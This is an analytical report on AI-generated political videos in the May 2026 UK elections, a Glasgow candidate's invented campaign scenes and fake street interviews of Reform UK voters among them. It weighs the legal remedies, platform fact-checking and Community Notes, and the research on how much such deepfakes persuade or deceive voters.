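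But deciding whether a candidate really said something is usually less political than deciding whether a tax policy will work. The Commission was already making the first kind of judgement in its deepfake pilot. With a marker, it would have even less to judge, because it would not have to decide whether a video misled anybody.

Investigations can also outlast a campaign. The outcome of the Norfolk Police case became public 19 days after the force's first contact with Freeman's office. An inquiry of that length into a video from late April would have ended after the vote. Section 106 also lets a court act more quickly, by ordering someone to stop repeating a false statement once it has seen initial evidence that the statement is false. Such an order works against a named opponent but is much less useful against an anonymous account. Penalties after an election can still deter candidates, who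 have seats and careers to lose.

### Whether the proposals would have covered the two cases

Most of these proposals are a response to deepfakes like Freeman's, in which someone else forges a politician's words, and they fit the two cases from May much less well.

| Proposal | Candidate's flattering video of himself | Voters who do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deepfakes of politicians | Possibly, unless it exempts people who consent | No |
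| Section 106 expressly covering AI | Probably not | No |
| Electoral offences on the priority list | Probably not | No |
| Transparency marker for campaigners | Probably | No |
| Ban on online political adverts | Only if he paid to promote it | Only if someone paid to promote it |
| AI labels from platforms | Yes, if the platform detects or learns of the AI | Yes, if the platform detects or learns of the AI |

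A ban would be an excessive response to Abdullah's videos. Read literally, it could stop candidates from using AI to show themselves opening a hospital they hope to build, even with a clear label. Most people would expect an exemption for those who consent to the use of their own likeness, which would cover Abdullah.

The marker suits his case better, because as a candidate he would count as a campaigner and the videos use his image. It would need careful drafting, since "manipulates" suggests changes to an existing recording, and his scenes were generated entirely by AI. It should also require a notice that viewers can see without opening the caption, with stronger wording than "digitally altered" for a visit that is wholly invented.

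The marker would not apply to the street interviews, because they contain no political figure. Parliament could extend it to realistic AI-generated people whom a campaigner presents as real voters. That would be worth doing, since parties have a reason to invent supporters and can easily label them. But it would help only when a party or another known campaigner published the clip, because an anonymous maker could ignore the rule with little risk.

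Platforms could label AI videos from anonymous accounts, but only if they recognise the AI content or the person posting admits to using it. The Government's argument that detection is unreliable is therefore strongest for the street interviews, which the proposed ban would not have covered.

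## Getting a video corrected, labelled or removed

Neither Full Fact nor the Electoral Commission could order anyone to take the two videos down, so any correction depended on persuading Facebook or the person who had posted the video. A fact-checker would normally start with the maker, who can act fastest, and leave the authorities until last. For a forged announcement that a candidate had withdrawn, it would make sense to contact the maker, the platform and the authorities at the same time.

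| Route | Who decides | What can happen | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the maker | The maker | Correction, clearer label or deletion | Abdullah acted before Full Fact's article appeared |
| Publish a fact check | The fact-checker | A public record, which may also prompt the maker to act | As long as the checking takes |
| Rate the post | The fact-checker picks the rating and Meta applies the penalties | A warning notice and fewer viewers | Meta sets no public deadline |
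| Report it to the platform | The platform | Removal of the post or the account | From days to months |
| Refer it to the Electoral Commission | The Commission | Advice, a warning to the victim, or a referral | Three hours was the pilot's target for warnings |
| Refer it to the police | Police and prosecutors | Investigation and possibly a charge | 19 days in the Freeman case, with no charge |

### Contacting the maker

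Abdullah replaced both posts after Full Fact contacted him. He was a candidate, so he had an obvious reason to cooperate. The correction did not reach people who had already watched the originals, because nobody told them the caption had changed.

Most of those who agree to correct something have a reputation to protect. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* counts 74 claims that leading politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others corrected or clarified that year, 23% more than in 2024. The charity published over 643 fact checks in the same period, about nine for every correction. Its requests probably succeed more often than one time in nine, since many checks concern posts from anonymous accounts, where there may be nobody to ask.

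Anonymous accounts rarely reply to fact-checkers. In December 2025 Full Fact tried to contact four Facebook accounts that had posted fake announcements attributed to Keir Starmer, and none replied. Full Fact did not say whether it had tried to contact the maker of the street interviews.

### Publishing the check

A fact-checker can publish without anyone's cooperation. An article gives voters, journalists and chatbots something to find when they look up a video, and it may embarrass the person who posted it. But an article about an obscure clip can also bring it to people who would never have come across it.

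The clip of street interviews seems to have disappeared from Facebook after the check. In a round-up for other news outlets, Full Fact wrote that it "appears to have been deleted", but did not say who deleted it. The maker may have deleted it to avoid attention or a penalty, or Meta may have removed it.

The deletion was less satisfactory than it sounds. Full Fact had checked fake AI content from the same account before, but the account had kept posting it. The deletion also left viewers with no explanation. Someone who saw the clip in April and looked for it again in May would have found nothing, while anyone who returned to Abdullah's page could read that the scenes were illustrative.

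### What a rating does to a post

Full Fact can also rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads under Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. The fact-checker chooses the post and the rating, and Meta decides what action to take. Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists six ratings: False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True.

The street interviews would presumably have qualified as False or Altered, the ratings that bring the heaviest penalties. Meta would then have added a notice to the clip, warned people who tried to share it and notified those who already had. It would also have shown the clip to far fewer people, stopped recommending it and refused to run it as an advert.

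However, Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* says, "We don't remove content just because it was fact-checked". If the clip did have a rating, that would explain why it disappeared only if the maker deleted it in response.

Meta's software looks for identical and nearly identical copies of a rated post and adds the notice to those too. It generally doesn't add the notice to posts that make a similar claim in a different form, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. This is sensible for written claims but a weakness with AI-generated video, because a maker can produce a new clip with a different street and different invented voters in minutes. A fact-checker would probably have to rate that clip separately.

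When an account repeatedly posts material rated False or Altered, Meta shows all of its posts to fewer people and stops recommending them for 90 days. Pages also lose the ability to advertise or earn money during that period. The account behind the street interviews might have qualified for these penalties, but Full Fact did not say whether it had rated the account's earlier posts, and Meta does not publish how many ratings make an account a repeat offender.

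In practice the penalties can be weak. What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examined 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checking organisation, had checked at least ten times each between 2020 and 2025. Fifty-one of them had at some point belonged to a scheme through which Facebook pays people for their content. Meta invited one page with 464 fact checks against it to join its newest scheme. Some pages collected as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta suspended their payments. 84% of the pages that lost payments got them back, and over half of the restrictions ended within a month.

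Some of those pages may have got their payments back early by correcting their posts, although several got them back while Raskrinkavanje's ratings still stood. Meta may also be stricter in Britain than in Bosnia. Meta did not answer What To Fix's questions.

### Whether Meta's exemption covers candidates

Full Fact has not reported rating either of the two election cases. The street interviews were probably eligible for a rating, but Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* excludes "speech from politicians" from the programme, which probably rules out Abdullah's videos.

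That policy does not define a politician, but Meta has previously counted candidates as politicians. Snopes (2022) quoted a company memo under which Donald Trump would become exempt once he clearly announced he was running for office. The exemption also covered photos and videos clearly labelled as the work of a politician or campaign. If Meta still used this definition in 2026, the exemption would almost certainly have covered a declared candidate posting videos of himself.

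Before the 2019 general election, Facebook (2019) defended the exemption to British readers, arguing that private companies should not judge the truth of what politicians say and that the UK had no such rules for leaflets, billboards or newspaper adverts either. This argument is reasonable for a disputed claim about taxes but much less convincing for an invented school visit, because checking whether a candidate visited the school doesn't require taking a political side.

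The exemption made little difference in Glasgow because Abdullah cooperated. If he had refused, Full Fact could still have published its article but probably could not have put a warning on his posts.

Under the 2019 policy, Facebook said it would still not let politicians share material that fact-checkers had already debunked. On that basis, the policy would not have protected a Reform UK candidate who reposted the street interviews after a False rating, although the same candidate could have commissioned a similar clip and posted it first.

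### Whether the programme still ran in the UK

Meta ended the programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections. In April that year, Full Fact warned that the programme's long-term future in the UK was uncertain. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the programme was still running outside the United States in June 2026, and Meta's policy page still described it in late November.

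It may not last, because in September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it hoped notes would end the need for professional fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The company gave no timetable. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes were not an adequate replacement and often relied on fact-checkers' work.

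### Who pays Full Fact

Meta pays Full Fact for its work on the programme. Full Fact's *Funding* gives the 2025 payment as £342,712, about 11% of the charity's income of £3,054,478. The amount depends on how much checking Full Fact does under the programme, so Full Fact has a financial reason to check Facebook posts and to want the programme to continue. Full Fact says its funders have no say over what it publishes. Its choice of stories in the spring gives this some support, because its largest election investigation was about leaflets, which earn it nothing from Meta.

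Google, whose watermark was important evidence in both cases, was a major funder of Full Fact until 2025. In 2024 the charity received more than £1 million, over a third of its income that year, from Google or funds that Google supports. In October 2025 it announced that Google had cut or not renewed all of this funding, although its 2025 accounts still show £360,109 from Google and a Google-supported fund. Full Fact then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. Mark Frankel, its head of public affairs, told Tobitt that the charity was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier.

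Google was therefore no longer paying Full Fact when the two checks appeared, but Frankel said he hoped it would return. That hope could have given Full Fact a reason to speak well of Google's tools, but it hardly affects these two findings, because neither depends on the watermark alone. Full Fact was also publishing unflattering tests of Google's chatbot at the time.

### Reporting a video to the platform

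Platforms can remove a post or a whole account, which a fact-check rating can't do, but they often won't remove a post just because it is false. Under its policy on fact-checked misinformation, Meta removes only material that adds to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm, and a video of a man saying he will vote for Reform UK doesn't do that. A report is more likely to succeed if it shows that an account has broken another rule, for example by disguising who runs it.

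Journalists and fact-checkers who contact a platform about a group of posts can get quick results. In March 2026 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) shared its findings about Danny Bones, an AI-made influencer whose creators had taken money from a registered UK political party. TikTok then blocked the creators' account, and Instagram removed several of the videos.

Platforms may respond differently to the same kind of material. Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025) describes videos in which a probably AI-made imitation of Starmer's voice announced fictional policies, such as a night-time curfew. TikTok removed all four accounts that Full Fact contacted it about, for harmfully misleading AI content. Meta referred Full Fact to a blog post about how it labels AI material, and Full Fact rated some of the Facebook posts itself.

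Full Fact first exposed these videos in September 2025. Over the next three months it checked at least 45 new claims in the same format, which together had been shared at least 163,000 times.

### Removing pages run from Vietnam

The Facebook pages that carried made-up stories about British politicians' good deeds, such as Nigel Farage rescuing 47 dogs, were a more persistent problem. Full Fact recorded 11 of these pages, with names such as "Britain Awakens". Facebook's location data showed that ten had at least one manager apparently based in Vietnam. Full Fact could not confirm where the managers were, and none of them replied to its messages.

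An earlier BBC Wales investigation into overseas content farms, which use AI to produce misleading posts in bulk, came up in the Welsh parliament on or shortly before 11 March, according to *Deepfakes, overseas content farms and the Senedd election* (2026). Hannah Blythyn, a Labour member, told the chamber that some of the posts falsely showed Welsh politicians, and called on governments to act.

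Full Fact reported that several of the 11 pages stayed active until BBC Wales contacted Meta that month, and that another disappeared later. The remaining six stayed up until Full Fact contacted Meta in May. Meta then removed them for breaking its rules on harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour.

Those six pages had stayed up through polling day, about two months after BBC Wales alerted Meta to the same kind of activity. BBC Wales may not have named all 11 pages, but Meta had the location data that Full Fact later used and could have looked for similar pages without waiting for another list.

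Similar networks have kept appearing, though nobody has shown that the same people came back with new British pages. In 2025 the news agency AFP found more than 30 baseball-themed pages, mostly run from Vietnam, that published false political claims, and Meta removed pages in response. In March 2026 Meta removed 13 pages from another Vietnam-based network, again after AFP contacted the company.

Removal was also incomplete during Canada's 2025 election. Researchers tracked fraudulent pages that used fake news stories and deepfakes of the prime minister, Mark Carney. Meta had taken down 41% of them by the morning of 24 April and 55% by the end of the day, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*. Some of the deepfakes then reappeared with slight changes.

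Removing a page slows these operators down because they lose its established audience. They lose little else, because AI has made posts cheap to produce and new pages are free to open. Removal would probably work better if Meta also stopped them from buying an audience. All 11 of the British-themed pages had paid for Facebook adverts aimed at people in the UK.

### Going to the Electoral Commission or the police

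Full Fact sent Abdullah's posts to the Electoral Commission, which replied with advice about clear labels. The Commission could do little more. Mann (2026) explains in *Could AI misinformation sway the Scottish election?* that it has no power to regulate what campaign material says. It deals with fakes that target candidates when they fall within its remit, and otherwise refers them to the police, broadcasters, political parties or the media regulator, Ofcom.

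Police Scotland can investigate an alleged false statement about a candidate, but reporting either video would have been of little use because neither seems to involve an offence.

With so many bodies involved, it can be hard to know which one to contact. Full Fact complained in June that responsibility was split between institutions with overlapping or unclear duties, and proposed a single statutory unit to coordinate the response to false information in elections and emergencies. This could save time when a deepfake appears two days before a vote, but it would have added little in the Glasgow case, where a message to the candidate was enough.

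### Whether fact checks and notes change behaviour

Corrections slow the spread of false posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied notes on X, where volunteers had been writing them for longer than on Meta's platforms. They compared posts that received a note with an estimate of how those posts would have done without one, based on similar posts that had none. Notes significantly reduced both engagement and reposts. Posts with notes passed through fewer successive rounds of reposting, but the number of people reposting in the largest round did not fall.

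A likely reason is that a note can't affect reposts made before it appeared, and a false post may already have had its busiest hours by then. The same is true of a Meta rating, which a fact-checker can apply only after finding and checking the post.

The people who post false material seem less affected. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found no statistically significant fall in the follower counts of users who received notes, apart from small, brief effects, mainly among large accounts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no sign that they became more careful afterwards. One of its analyses covered 7,177 accounts, so a large improvement would probably have shown up. The account behind the street interviews fits this pattern, although a single account can't confirm it.

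These results concern notes that carry no penalty. Meta's ratings can also reduce an account's reach and income, which should deter people more, but the Bosnian figures suggest that Meta often does not carry out this threat.

Corrections also reduce belief, though not completely. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a specific warning shown before the video removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. Most people who watched the street interviews on Facebook before Full Fact's check had no such warning and would have had to come across the correction later. Frankel called the ability to label posts on Meta's platforms an "absolute godsend" because it reaches people who would never visit Full Fact's website. Full Fact is paid for that work, but the point is fair.

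If Meta replaces the programme in Britain, many false posts may go uncorrected. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a community note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that its notes were newer than X's and that it was labelling twice as many posts a day as under the old American programme. Mantzarlis's figures and Meta's can both be true if volunteers are correcting different posts from the ones professional fact-checkers would choose.

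Meta also said that its American scheme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people saw one in July 2026. That is about one published note for every 28 contributors. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) attributes this ratio partly to the rule that people with opposing political views must agree before a note appears. On X, only about a tenth of the notes people write are published. A note on the street interviews might have been approved, since a watermark is hard to dispute, but agreement takes time and the clip appeared shortly before the vote.

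Notes have one clear advantage over ratings in that they can appear on politicians' posts. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that some did in the American midterms of November 2026, the first national vote there since Meta dropped its fact-checkers, although not all of the notes were really fact checks. Under that system, Facebook users in Glasgow could have added a warning to Abdullah's videos even if he had refused to change them.

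## Estimating how many voters such videos reach and what effect they have

No public figures show how many people watched either set of videos. Full Fact gave no view or share counts for the Glasgow posts or the street interviews. Complete counts can't be taken from the posts now, because Abdullah took his down and uploaded the videos again, so any count on the new posts leaves out views of the originals, and the street interviews seem to be gone from Facebook.

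A view count would have been only a rough guide to how many voters a video reached. One person can watch a video several times, and a platform may count someone who scrolled past after a few seconds. Many viewers also can't vote in the election concerned. This matters most for Abdullah, since only people registered in Glasgow Southside could vote for him. The street interviews promoted a party that was standing across Britain, so far more of their viewers could have voted for it.

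In the 2025 Hamilton, Larkhall and Stonehouse by-election, Reform UK ran Facebook adverts with a selectively edited video of Anas Sarwar, the Scottish Labour leader. Carman estimates that they cost £20,000 to £25,000 and puts their impressions, meaning appearances on a screen, at over a million. No Scottish constituency has anywhere near a million voters, so many of these impressions must have been repeats or gone to people who lived elsewhere. Labour won the seat, but that does not show that the adverts had no effect.

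At that price, £250 would buy at least 10,000 impressions. Nothing suggests that anybody paid to promote either of the 2026 videos, but a small budget could have greatly increased their reach.

An unpaid post's reach depends heavily on what the platform recommends. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compares AI-generated and other misleading posts on X that received Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were also more often entertaining and positive in tone, and a language model rated them slightly less believable and less harmful.

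Both election cases were flattering, and one came from a little-known candidate, so they resemble the posts in that study. But the study probably overstates how widely such material usually spreads. A post gets a note only if somebody notices it, so the comparison leaves out AI videos that hardly anyone saw.

Platforms may also favour some political posts over others. According to Ball, Rangarajan said the Electoral Commission had detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election, a form of interference that would probably need a social media company's involvement. Where that happens, an account's follower count is a poor guide to how many people see its posts.

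### What voters remember seeing

Surveys give a broader picture of exposure, but they measure what people think they saw. The largest figure comes from Opinium, which polled people for the think tank Demos about AI-made content concerning a candidate or politician. The Electoral Commission asked about deepfakes.

| Survey | People asked | Content they recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral Commission, 2024 general election | UK voters | A deepfake | About 25% |
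| Opinium, 30 April to 6 May 2026 | UK adults | AI-made content about a candidate or politician | 30% |
| Electoral Commission, 2026 Senedd election | People in Wales | Deepfake material | 12% |
| Electoral Commission, 2026 local elections | People in England | Deepfake material | About 10% |

Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,005 UK adults, with extra interviews to bring the samples in Scotland and Wales to 1,000 each. Thirty per cent of all UK adults would be about 16.5 million people. The usual margin of error for a sample of 2,005 is about two percentage points, or 1.1 million people, in either direction.

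Mistaken recall could produce a much larger error. People overcount when they mistake a genuine but odd-looking clip for AI, remember a video of Donald Trump, or confuse seeing a news report about deepfakes with seeing a deepfake. They undercount when they forget what they saw or never realise it was AI.

The size of the problem is easier to see in an invented example. Suppose that half of the people who really saw AI-made political content recognised it and remembered it for the survey. The number who answer "yes" is then that half, plus everyone who saw no such content but wrongly thinks they did. All of these combinations would produce a result of 30%:

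| Share who really saw such content | Share of the others who wrongly think they did |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 0% |

The survey alone can't show which row is closest to the truth. It is also least informative about the viewers who matter most, those who took an AI-made video for real footage, because they would have no reason to report seeing one.

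Someone who believed Abdullah had visited the school would answer "no", while someone who read the caption would answer "yes". Even a viewer who spotted the AI in the street interviews would be right to answer "no", because the clip contains no candidate or politician.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between Opinium's 30% and the Commission's 12% in Wales. AI-made content about a politician includes labelled satire, illustrations and pictures that parties have made of their own leaders. Many people would not call those deepfakes.

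The fall since 2024 is harder to explain. The Electoral Commission found that around a quarter of the voters it surveyed after that year's general election reported seeing or hearing a deepfake. In 2026 the figures for Wales and England were only about half as high, although the tools had become cheaper and better. The fall may be entirely because a general election attracts more attention than a devolved or local one. People may also have noticed fewer deepfakes because the deepfakes had improved. Recall of misinformation in general did not fall in the same way, since more than half of respondents reported seeing some in 2024 and again in both countries in 2026.

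People can also accurately recall a deepfake without having been misled by it. During the 2024 campaign, Full Fact's editor, Steve Nowottny, saw "relatively few signs" of deepfakes gaining traction, according to Press Gazette. One video from that campaign used an imitation of the broadcaster David Dimbleby's voice to announce that the Conservatives had won no seats. Fact-checkers at the PA news agency thought it was probably satire because it reported the result before the election had taken place. A voter who remembered it would count as having heard a deepfake, whether they believed it or laughed at it.

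### Concern about misinformation

In a YouGov poll for Full Fact at the end of March 2026, only 3% of UK adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. The same share said they were very confident they could tell genuine political information online from fake.

These answers measure confidence rather than skill, and the 3% excludes people who found the task fairly easy. The low figure may still be realistic, because few participants in the CESS experiment could pick out the altered video.

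The poll also found that 80% of adults were concerned about political misinformation, 32% of them very concerned. YouGov then asked those concerned people whether it had affected them over the past year:

| Negative effect reported | Share of concerned people | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in political institutions | 48% | 38% |
| Confidence that elections are free and fair | 42% | 34% |
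| Likelihood of voting | 27% | 22% |

The 48% is a share of the four in five people who were concerned, though Gulf Today reported it as nearly half of the public. The lower figures are still high, but they are weak evidence that misinformation causes distrust, because people who distrust politicians for other reasons may readily agree that misinformation is to blame.

Turnout in May is a useful check on what people said in March about misinformation and voting. In Wales it was 51.7%, the highest at any Senedd election, and 86% of voters there were confident that the election was well run, according to Betteley. In England, turnout was the highest at comparable local elections for a decade, as Lowther reported. If misinformation made a fifth of adults less likely to vote, something else more than offset the effect. A close contest or strong feelings about the parties could have done so, but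 the record turnout makes a large effect on voting less likely.

Scottish voters were worried too. In February 2026, the Scottish Election Study asked around 735 people about four threats: AI-generated fake news, deepfakes, foreign trolls and undisclosed political funding, or "dark money". Almost everyone had heard of AI-generated fake news, and most expected it to have at least a fair amount of influence on the result. Awareness varied little by age. Around 30% had never heard of dark money.

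Concern varied more by party, with Labour voters the most concerned about these threats and Reform UK voters the least. Carman thinks people worry more about manipulation when they believe it is aimed at their own side, and suggests that the advert about Sarwar may have affected Labour supporters in this way. If so, Reform voters would have had little reason to object to the street interviews, which favoured their party.

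People who were more worried about the four threats were also less satisfied with how democracy was working in Scotland. The coefficient was −0.25 after Carman allowed for age, gender, social grade, party and views on independence. If both measures are standardised, as the notation usually indicates, someone one standard deviation more worried was a quarter of a standard deviation less satisfied. Carman acknowledges that the causation could run the other way, with dissatisfied people quicker to see threats.

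In the Commission's research on Wales, 54% of candidates said they had experienced harassment, intimidation or threats, and women were more likely to be abused. The figure doesn't measure how much of the abuse involved AI. But because many candidates already face hostility, a deepfake could do harm by encouraging abuse even if it changed no votes.

### Whether invented voters change real opinions

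A street interview shows viewers a handful of opinions but not how many other people share them. Viewers may still rely on those opinions later when judging what the public thinks, because a face and a voice are easier to remember than a percentage. Communication researchers call this exemplification.

Brosius and Bathelt (1994), in *The Utility of Exemplars in Persuasive Communications*, gave participants news reports that described how opinion was divided and presented several individual views. When those views did not match the overall division, participants' estimates of majority opinion tended to follow the individual views. Their own opinions moved less. In *Vox Pop & Polls*, Daschmann (2000) found something similar with election coverage, where statements from individual voters shaped readers' impressions of public opinion more than poll results did.

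These findings suggest that a viewer who knows Reform UK's poll rating could still think, after watching the clip, that the party was more popular than that. The clip's nearly unanimous answers increase this risk. But participants in these experiments were reading or hearing what looked like professional news, and people may give less weight to a Facebook post from an account they don't know.

A false impression of popularity matters to an election only if it changes how people vote. The bandwagon effect, in which people move towards whichever side appears to be winning, seems to be real. In *The Bandwagon Effect in an Online Voting Experiment With Real Political Organizations*, Farjam (2021) found that options leading in the polls gained about 7% of the vote on average.

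Stronger evidence comes from real elections in France. Some of its overseas territories voted after mainland exit polls had made the result clear, until a 2005 change had them vote earlier. *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) used this change to estimate that knowing the exit polls had cut turnout by about 11 percentage points, and that people who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner.

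Voters in both studies had much better information than the street interviews provide. An exit poll comes close to announcing the result, while the clip shows a few passers-by on one street. The clip's effect on votes should therefore be much smaller. It changes a vote only if a viewer believes it, raises their estimate of Reform's support, cares about that estimate and votes differently because of it, and each step excludes some viewers.

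The clip could even have cost Reform votes. A viewer who disliked the party and thought it was about to win might have turned out to stop it, or switched to the rival that seemed most likely to beat it. This is most likely in Scotland's constituencies, because voters have less reason to unite behind one opponent in Scotland's regional vote or Wales's party-list vote.

One clip is also a modest attempt to fake popular support. Organised campaigns do this by repeating the same message through many accounts, which is known as astroturfing. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet, described a network of profiles that shared, liked and commented on one another's posts to increase their reach. The profiles stopped posting when the Iranian government shut down the country's internet. The Ferret has also exposed similar campaigns that people ran without AI, including ones against Scottish independence,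 the regulation of vaping and a ban on electric shock collars for dogs.

Astroturfing can change minds, at least briefly. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) ran an experiment with 2,353 people in Germany to test pro-Russian comments made to look like the views of ordinary users. The comments shifted some participants' opinions and made them less certain. AI video could make this kind of campaign more persuasive, because a person speaking in the street seems harder to fake than a written comment. But nobody has shown that the account behind the Reform clip belonged to an astroturfing network.

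### Whether invented events win votes

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues gave 7,609 Americans political messages as either videos or written transcripts. Participants were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they watched the video than when they read the transcript, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing their political attitudes.

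Abdullah's videos could therefore have convinced viewers that he had visited a school without persuading many of them to support him. A voter can believe that a candidate toured a hospital and still prefer another party's hospital policies.

AI does not seem to give a false story much extra credibility either. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested deepfakes of an invented scandal on 5,750 Americans. Nearly half believed the scandal had happened, but audio and written versions convinced about as many.

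Deepfakes can damage the reputation of the person they show. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) showed some of 278 Dutch participants a deepfake of a Christian Democrat politician making an offensive joke about Christ. Those who saw it thought less of the politician afterwards, but their attitudes to his party hardly changed. The sample is small, and an insult to a politician's own supporters is a much stronger stimulus than a pleasant classroom scene.

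Research on ordinary campaign adverts is a better guide to the likely size of the effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, in which an advert changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) reviews 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the average effect on how people voted is zero.

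Timing partly explains the difference. Coppock and colleagues measured opinions soon after people had watched an advert, and Kalla and Broockman found that early effects tend to fade before election day. The 0.7-point figure is therefore fairly generous for a video that people saw once in April.

Even at that rate, the street interviews could hardly have changed the result in Glasgow Southside. Reform UK's candidate finished 11,029 votes behind Holly Bruce. If everyone the clip persuaded had switched from Bruce to Reform, the party would have needed 5,515 of them to win. At 0.7 for every 100 viewers, that would take about 788,000 viewers in a constituency where 38,499 people voted. A regional seat can depend on far fewer votes, so a very widely seen clip could matter more there, but there is no evidence that this one was widely seen.

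Abdullah received only 147 votes, which puts a firmer limit on the effect of the videos. Even if they won him every vote, they could not have affected who won. This limit holds however many people watched, though the videos may still have had a fairly large effect on the few who did. Most of the American experiments involved well-known candidates or party labels, but voters who know nothing about an independent have more to learn from a video of him.

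Some people treat invented good deeds as a reason to vote for someone. Under the made-up story about Nigel Farage and the animal shelter, Full Fact found a comment that read, "Many people will vote for a person who shows compassion to animals." If comments like this came from real people, they show that the story convinced some readers, but not how many, because most people who see a post never comment and those who doubted the story may have scrolled on.

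### Doubt about genuine footage

AI-made videos can also do harm by making people less willing to believe real ones. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) tested versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama on 2,005 people in the UK. Participants were more likely to be left unsure than deceived, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. Doubts about the SNP's retouched photograph of John Swinney were a small example of the same problem in the Scottish campaign.

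Politicians could take advantage of this by dismissing a genuine recording as a deepfake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by a response from the politician. Falsely calling a written report misinformation increased support for the politician more than apologising or saying nothing did. The tactic mostly failed when the evidence was a video.

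This reassuring result may not last. The tactic fails against video because people still regard footage as strong evidence, and each convincing AI-made video gives them another reason to doubt it. Doubt can also hurt politicians who are telling the truth, as George Freeman found when people questioned his denial.

### The harm-risk study

Full Fact and the University of Westminster have tried to separate AI content that could cause serious harm from content that is merely false. They used a model that *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes as a way for fact-checkers to decide which claims are worth checking. Cunliffe-Jones developed it from a study of 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, comparing those that had caused harm with similar ones that had not.

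Under the model, a harm must be a substantial injury that others can verify, such as damage to health, violence or a distorted public policy. A false belief or a brief emotional reaction does not qualify. There must also be evidence that similar claims have caused the harm before and that the conditions for it exist now.

Fact-checkers then work through three questions, starting with whether a person who believed the claim would misunderstand something important. A report of an air crash that names the wrong type of plane would usually count as only narrowly inaccurate, but a report that names the wrong winner of an election would not.

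Next, they ask whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm. The number needed depends on the harm. One believer carried out the attack on a Washington restaurant that followed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, but changing an election result takes thousands. Without direct evidence of belief, fact-checkers consider how plausible, easy to take in and emotional the claim is, whether it repeats a familiar story, and how credible its source appears.

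Finally, they ask whether people who believe the claim are able and motivated to act on it. The harm may be immediate, or it may come after people have met the same or similar claims many times.

Full Fact reported on the two election cases after the period covered by the study, but the questions are easy to apply to them:

| Question | Glasgow videos | Street interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Would believers misunderstand something important? | Yes, they would think the visits and rallies took place | Yes, they would think real voters gave these answers |
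| Did enough people believe it to affect the election? | Almost certainly not | Unknown, but unlikely |
| Could believers act on it? | Only if they could vote in Glasgow Southside | Yes, wherever they could vote for Reform UK |

Neither case seems seriously harmful on its own. The street interviews are more troubling because they are plausible and easy to follow and repeat, and any harm would probably come from the repetition.

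Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* applies the model to 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content from 1 January 2025 to 31 March 2026. People in the UK had seen these pieces tens of millions of times in total.

| Finding | Items | Share of the 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Substantially false or misleading | 94 | 83.9% |
| Substantive potential for a specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
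| Little or no potential for a specific harm | 66 | 58.9% |

Under the model, a narrowly inaccurate claim has no potential to cause specific harm as misinformation. The 66 items should therefore be the 18 narrowly inaccurate ones plus 48 that were misleading but unlikely to lead to anything serious. So only about half of the 94 misleading items had the potential to cause a specific harm.

The possible harms included social unrest, abuse, financial scams, damage to health and changes in political attitudes. Full Fact counted 58 potential outcomes, which is more than the number of harmful items because one item can have several. Of these outcomes, 39 could affect a large part of society or all of it.

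None of these percentages describes AI content in the UK as a whole. Full Fact's collection, which includes videos, fabricated audio, altered images and false statements from chatbots, is not a random sample, and Full Fact calls it a snapshot. Harmful items are also easier to find because they spread further and attract more complaints.

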